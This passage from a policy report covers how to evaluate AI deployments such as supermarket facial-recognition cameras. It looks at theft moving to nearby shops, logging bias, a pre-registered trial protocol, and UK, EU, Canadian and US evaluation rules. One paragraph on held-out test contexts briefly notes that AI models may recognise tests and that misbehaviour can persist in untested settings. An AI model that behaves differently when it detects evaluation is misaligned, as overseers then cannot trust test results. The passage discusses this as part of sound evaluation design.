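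Privacy is the biggest problem with measuring displacement between shops. Where stores keep separate watchlists, as in the Foodstuffs trial, an independent body could match the lists, publish only totals and then delete the matches. Some people would reasonably object even to that, since the lists can contain innocent people.

### Measures the system does not produce

Even a well-designed trial needs an outcome that the AI system cannot change just by recording more or less. The French researchers had this problem with the unemployment register, because a young person who left it might have found a job or given up looking. They surveyed people instead, by internet, telephone and post, and 79% responded to the first round.

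Different deployments need different measures:

| Measure | What the evaluator does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stock loss | Compares the goods on the shelves with deliveries and sales | Violence and abuse; it also mixes shoplifting with staff theft, damage and clerical errors |
| Victim surveys | Asks staff, customers or users what has happened to them, with and without the system | Harm that people forget or never notice, such as money laundering |
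| Random samples of content | Draws posts or advertisements at random, in proportion to views, and has people label them | Harm on other platforms |
| Test purchases | Orders goods from advertisements to see whether they arrive | Scams that do not sell goods, and the number of real victims |
| Held-out test contexts | Tests an AI model in settings that the developer did not use to train or adjust it | Settings that nobody thought of, and models that recognise the test |

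Stock loss is probably the best check on a theft log, because it includes thefts nobody saw. If logged thefts fall by 30% while unexplained losses stay the same, the retailer should first suspect that thefts are going unrecorded. Nearby shops should count their stock on the same dates to check whether theft has moved there.

A random sample stops being random if the platform can tell what the evaluator is looking at, as Meta could with searches of its Ad Library. The evaluator needs to draw the sample from a record of what users saw and label it before the platform can remove anything.

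For AI models, the evaluator should choose the held-out contexts before training begins and keep them from the people who train the model. Otherwise the developer may fix the failures found in those contexts, which would then no longer be held out. Testing an earlier version of the model, from before safety training, in the same contexts helps to distinguish misbehaviour that the training moved there from misbehaviour that was already there and that the training failed to remove.

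### When the tool changes the record

Independent measures matter most when the AI system also changes how staff record incidents. Suppose each group of ten stores actually had 2,000 thefts in the first year and logged half of them. The cameras cut thefts to 1,400 in the stores that had them, while thefts in the nearby stores rose to 2,300. If every store still logs half, the logged figures match the original example. The next table shows what happens if only the stores with cameras start logging a different share.

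| Share logged in stores with cameras | Incidents logged there | Apparent direct effect | Apparent net effect | WDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 700 | 300 fewer | 150 fewer | −0.50 |
| 60% | 840 | 160 fewer | 10 fewer | −0.94 |
| 40% | 560 | 440 fewer | 290 fewer | −0.34 |

The number of thefts is the same in every row, but slightly better logging makes the cameras seem to have moved nearly all the theft elsewhere, and slightly worse logging makes them seem almost twice as useful as they are. If the share logged rose to about 71%, the number of logged thefts would not change, and calculating the quotient would require dividing by zero. The control stores cannot correct for this, because their recording has not changed. In New Zealand, the control stores' logging weakened instead.

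The people who keep the data can cause the same damage even when nothing changes in the stores. Milwaukee's police switched to a new data system during Cahill's study period. All arrest data from before the switch and three months of crime data went missing, so Cahill had to estimate crime for the missing months and drop the planned analysis of arrests.

One remedy is to measure the share of incidents that stores log. With the retailer's permission, an evaluator could send in actors to take marked goods and count how often a store logs the theft. If a store logs 30 of 50 staged thefts, the estimated share is 60%, so 840 logged incidents imply 1,400 thefts. But with only 50 tests, the true number could be from about 1,140 to 1,810. With 500 tests, the range narrows to about 1,310 to 1,510, but the staged thefts would add noticeably to the store's total. Reviewing randomly chosen hours of ordinary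 CCTV footage may be cheaper, provided the reviewers don't know which stores have the system.

Another remedy is to run the system silently before launch, so that it recognises people but alerts nobody. This would show how many offenders stay away when no one challenges them, which is the baseline that Sainsbury's 92% figure lacks. It also raises an ethical problem, because the system would scan shoppers without protecting anyone and might recognise a violent offender without warning staff. Keeping the trial short and still alerting staff to people with a record of violence would reduce the problem but make the baseline less complete.

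### A protocol to fix before deployment

An evaluator who chooses the catchment after seeing the results can nearly always find one that went up or one that went down. With 20 possible areas, times and types of offence, about one will show a "significant" change by chance even if nothing moved. The retailer in the example could avoid this by publishing a plan before it switches on the cameras:

1. State whether the claim is about the ten stores or the whole town.
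2. List the places, times and methods to which harm could move, and choose one main catchment. Treat the rest as exploratory.
3. Choose distant controls with similar numbers of incidents and similar past trends. If there are enough towns, draw lots for coverage; if not, draw lots for the order in which towns get the cameras.
4. Collect at least a year of figures before launch, and keep the recording rules the same in all stores. Add one measure that the system does not produce, such as stock loss.
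5. Calculate the smallest displacement the trial could detect. If it is larger than the number of incidents the cameras are likely to prevent, enlarge the trial or drop the claim about the town.
6. Count the result as displacement if incidents in the main catchment rise relative to its controls, the 95% interval excludes zero and the independent measure also rises.
7. Count it as no substantial displacement only if the interval excludes a rise as large as a quarter of the fall in the treated stores. Call anything else unclear.
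8. Publish the counts for every group, whatever the result.

The choice of one quarter is a judgment, and a retailer could defend a different fraction if it was chosen in advance. The independent measure in step 6 guards against being misled by a rise that comes only from nearby staff logging more, perhaps because they have heard about the trial.

Under these rules, the invented trial would count as displacement if stock loss also rose in the nearby stores, because the interval for the extra incidents there runs from 24 to 276. The retailer could conclude that incidents had fallen in its own stores, but not that the total had fallen, because the interval for the net effect includes zero. Even if incidents nearby had not risen at all, the result would have been unclear, because the interval would have extended to a rise of about 124, above the limit of 75. The retailer would have needed about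 three times as many stores to rule out substantial displacement.

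## What official guidance and law require evaluators to check

Few deployers have to run a trial as thorough as the one for the thirty stores. Governments require or advise some deployers to examine the effects of their AI systems, but almost never to measure harm that moves elsewhere.

Official documents distinguish an impact *assessment*, which predicts before deployment what a system may do, from an impact *evaluation*, which measures what the system did compared with what would have happened without it. If a supermarket installs cameras to deter theft, its assessment might predict that some thieves will go to the shop across the road, and evaluators would later count the thefts there. They would also need that shop's theft figures from before the cameras went up, which they will have only if somebody thought of the shop in time. British guidance deals mainly with evaluation, whereas the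 EU, Canadian and US rules mainly require assessments.

### British guidance

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises central government and public services to plan the evaluation before roll-out and write a theory of change, which sets out how the system should achieve its results and what could go wrong. The theory should cover "risks and potential unintended consequences", and evaluators should consider how to measure the harmful ones. The guidance doesn't discuss displacement or spillovers, so evaluators have to think of them themselves. It does suggest holding a "pre-mortem", a meeting at which people assume that the system has failed and propose reasons. Displacement would probably come up quickly if the meeting included people from nearby places where the problem might move.

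The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the general guide to evaluation for central government, is more explicit. According to the UK Government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), the May revision covers spillovers and displacement in its material on interventions that target a particular place, such as a town centre. The book counts both good and bad effects on neighbouring areas as spillovers, and describes displacement as a "corresponding deterioration somewhere else". But the wording is weak, because it states only that measurement of these effects "may be considered". The definitions are also geographic, so they fit cameras in a town better than a bank's fraud monitor.

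The Magenta Book's advice on value for money gives a stronger reason to count displaced harm. It says evaluators should compare all the costs and benefits that affect the population's welfare. A theft that moves across the road harms the population about as much as before, so an evaluator who follows this advice cannot count the move as a saving.

Departments must also enter their evaluations in a government registry. Publishing a detailed plan in advance is good practice but not compulsory.

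The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* advises police forces to test an AI tool after roll-out, preferably in a randomised trial. It tells them to think of the benefits they want and "structure the evaluation to capture them", while continuing to monitor risks they have already identified. They should also check whether the tool affects some groups differently. The advice does not mention displacement, although the College's summary of hot-spot policing does. It asks forces to find out where officers spend any hours the tool saves, and a force could similarly check whether crime has moved elsewhere.

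### A grant scheme with AI fraud checks

The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* uses a hypothetical public-sector example. A department gives people grants to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions, and an AI system flags applications that may be fraudulent, for instance when different photographs show the same evidence. Officers review the flagged applications and make the decisions.

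The department randomly chooses which officers get the system. Those who have it reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and those without it reject 5% of another 20,000, a difference of 1,000 rejections. Appeals are equally common and equally successful in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

Wrongful rejections can increase while the rate of successful appeals stays the same, because the guidance defines that rate as the share of *rejected* applications that the department later overturns. Suppose the rate is 5% in both groups, and officers without the system rejected 1,000 applications while officers with it rejected 2,000. The first group wrongly rejected at least 50 applications and the second at least 100. A footnote in the guidance acknowledges that some wrongly rejected applicants never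 appeal, and suggests having other people check the decisions afterwards.

The trial also covers only one scheme. A fraudster the department turns away might apply for a different grant or submit better photographs next time. The evaluator could look for the same names, addresses and bank accounts in later applications across government, though some fraudsters would change them.

### European law

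The EU AI Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights that using a high-risk system "may produce" before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must cover the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise.

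A deployer could include people outside its premises among those groups, but it only has to predict harm to them, not measure it. Private banks' fraud alerts fall outside this duty because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

The duty has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and deployers' obligations for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Deployers will have to notify the national market surveillance authority when they complete an assessment, according to a guide by Agent Liability EU. The Act's 2024 text also requires public authorities to put a summary in an EU database.

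The Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from their services. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance.

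A yearly assessment can draw on what has happened since the last one, so it is closer to an evaluation than a single forecast is. But the company does not have to estimate what would have happened without its system. It also has to assess only risks "in the Union". If Meta's software moved blocked ads out of Taiwan, the extra risk would count if they went to France but not if they went to Brazil. A platform also would not have to measure abuse by banned users on other companies' sites.

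### Canada and the United States

Before using an automated decision system, Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's design and its possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. It also covers how long those effects would last and whether they are reversible. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for review and human involvement. Departments must also monitor systems for unintended outcomes after launch. These could include displacement, but the rules do not require departments to look for it.

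An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, agencies must test it and assess its expected benefits, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. They must then monitor it for adverse effects, but they have no specific duty to measure harm outside the programme.

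| Instrument | Who should act | When | Harm outside the deployment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* | Central government and public services (advice) | Plan before roll-out, measure during and after | Only if evaluators list it as an unintended consequence | Central government follows the Magenta Book |
| Magenta Book | Central government | Before, during and after | "May be considered" for place-based work | Normally within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version |
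| College of Policing | Police forces (advice) | After roll-out | Not mentioned | Forces send results to the College |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies | Before first use, from December 2027 | Predicted at most | Summary from public authorities |
| Digital Services Act | Largest platforms and search engines | Every year and before major changes | Only in the EU and from the company's own service | Yes, without confidential details |
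| Canadian assessment | Federal departments | Before use | No specific duty | Yes |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Before use, then monitoring | No specific duty | No general duty to publish assessments |

### Applying the rules to a supermarket

Hardly any of these rules would bind a supermarket. The British, Canadian and US documents are for public bodies, and the Digital Services Act is for online services. Article 27 of the AI Act would not apply either, even though the Act classes remote facial recognition as high-risk, because a supermarket is neither a public body nor, in the usual sense, a provider of public services. A supermarket in the EU would still need a data protection assessment, but this concerns the people whose faces it scans, not the customers and staff of nearby shops. The New Zealand privacy inquiry similarly examined whether the cameras complied with privacy law.

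A retailer that chose to follow the rules anyway would ask rather different questions from those for the grant office. The next table compares the two sets and leaves out the Digital Services Act, which fits neither case.

| Instrument | Supermarket cameras | Fraud flags in a grant office |
|---|---|---|
| *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* | Did incidents fall compared with similar stores, and did anything unintended happen? | Did officers correctly reject more applications without wrongly rejecting more? |
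| Magenta Book | Did theft rise in neighbouring areas, and was the total benefit worth the cost? | Did the public gain more than it lost, including from wrong rejections? |
| College of Policing | Did staff check matches properly, and did errors affect some groups more? | Did officers use their own judgment or just accept the flags? |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Which shoppers could a false match harm, and how could they complain? | Which applicants could a false flag harm, and how could they complain? |
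| Canadian assessment | How serious and reversible would a wrongful ban be? | How serious and reversible would a wrongful refusal be? |
| US memorandum | Do the expected benefits justify the costs and the effects on privacy? | Can applicants appeal, and does the system keep working as expected? |

Only the Magenta Book would prompt the retailer to look at neighbouring areas, and that check is optional. The three assessments focus on people the system might wrong directly. That is reasonable for laws about rights, and it covers the innocent shoppers left out of the 16% figure from New Zealand. But a retailer could answer every question in the assessments well and still not know whether theft had fallen or moved elsewhere.

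### The cost of checking

The most common objection to further duties is that companies already face too many. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's amendment only postponed the problem. The Council of the EU itself acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

The Council attributes that burden to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. This shows that unclear duties are expensive, but not how much it would cost to measure displacement. Article 27 doesn't require that measurement, which would add its own costs, such as stock counts in other people's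 shops.

The duty to evaluate should be proportionate. The Magenta Book reserves substantial evaluations for interventions that are costly, risky, high-profile or likely to produce new learning. It also recommends judging a pilot by the cost of the full roll-out. By that test, Sainsbury's two-store trial deserved a serious evaluation, because the company now plans to have cameras in more than 200 stores. A corner shop with one camera would need to do little more than keep an honest log.

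A cheap evaluation can also be worse than none, because a small study that finds "no displacement" could encourage a chain to install cameras in hundreds of stores. The Magenta Book recommends larger samples when an intervention has a recognised risk of harm.

### Confidentiality and competitors' data

Retailers have good reasons to keep some details of an evaluation secret. Naming the stores where cameras worked badly would help thieves, and a watchlist contains personal data. These reasons don't justify withholding the whole evaluation. The Magenta Book recommends being "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". A retailer could publish the total incidents for each group of stores (treated, nearby and distant) and give an auditor the figures for each store. Very large platforms already publish their risk assessments and audit reports with confidential parts removed.

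A harder objection to answer is that a deployer cannot measure harm in places whose records it cannot see. Sainsbury's has no right to see a rival's incident log, and penalising it for lacking that access would be unfair. Somebody else therefore has to collect the data.

Britain's payments regulator has shown that a shared evaluator can work. It hired a consultancy, Frontier Economics, which could compare figures that the banks would never have shown one another. A shared evaluator also needs every firm to count in the same way. For programmes made up of several projects, the Magenta Book recommends common measures, clear instructions on what to record and some checks that people follow them.

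A trade body such as the British Retail Consortium could pool the data more cheaply, but it represents its members and may not cover the shops to which theft moves, including many nearby convenience stores. The police can collect reports from any shop, but they record only a small share of thefts. Privacy regulators can inspect the cameras, though measuring theft is not their main job.

For shops, the most practical evaluator is probably a university or consultancy that the two retail trade bodies and the police appoint together. It could collect monthly counts from every willing shop in a few towns, with and without cameras, and publish only totals. The main risk is that the shops displaced thieves are most likely to target are the least likely to keep good logs, so the project would have to pay for stock counts there.

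Funding also affects independence. The College of Policing recommends that forces consider an independent evaluator for higher-risk tools, but it also suggests asking the supplier to pay, because a good evaluation would make the product more attractive to other forces. A supplier that pays for a study has an interest in a favourable result. Forces could reduce the risk of bias by choosing the evaluator themselves, publishing the plan before the trial and requiring publication whatever the result. A small levy on all suppliers would be better, because no single company would be paying for the evaluation of its own product.
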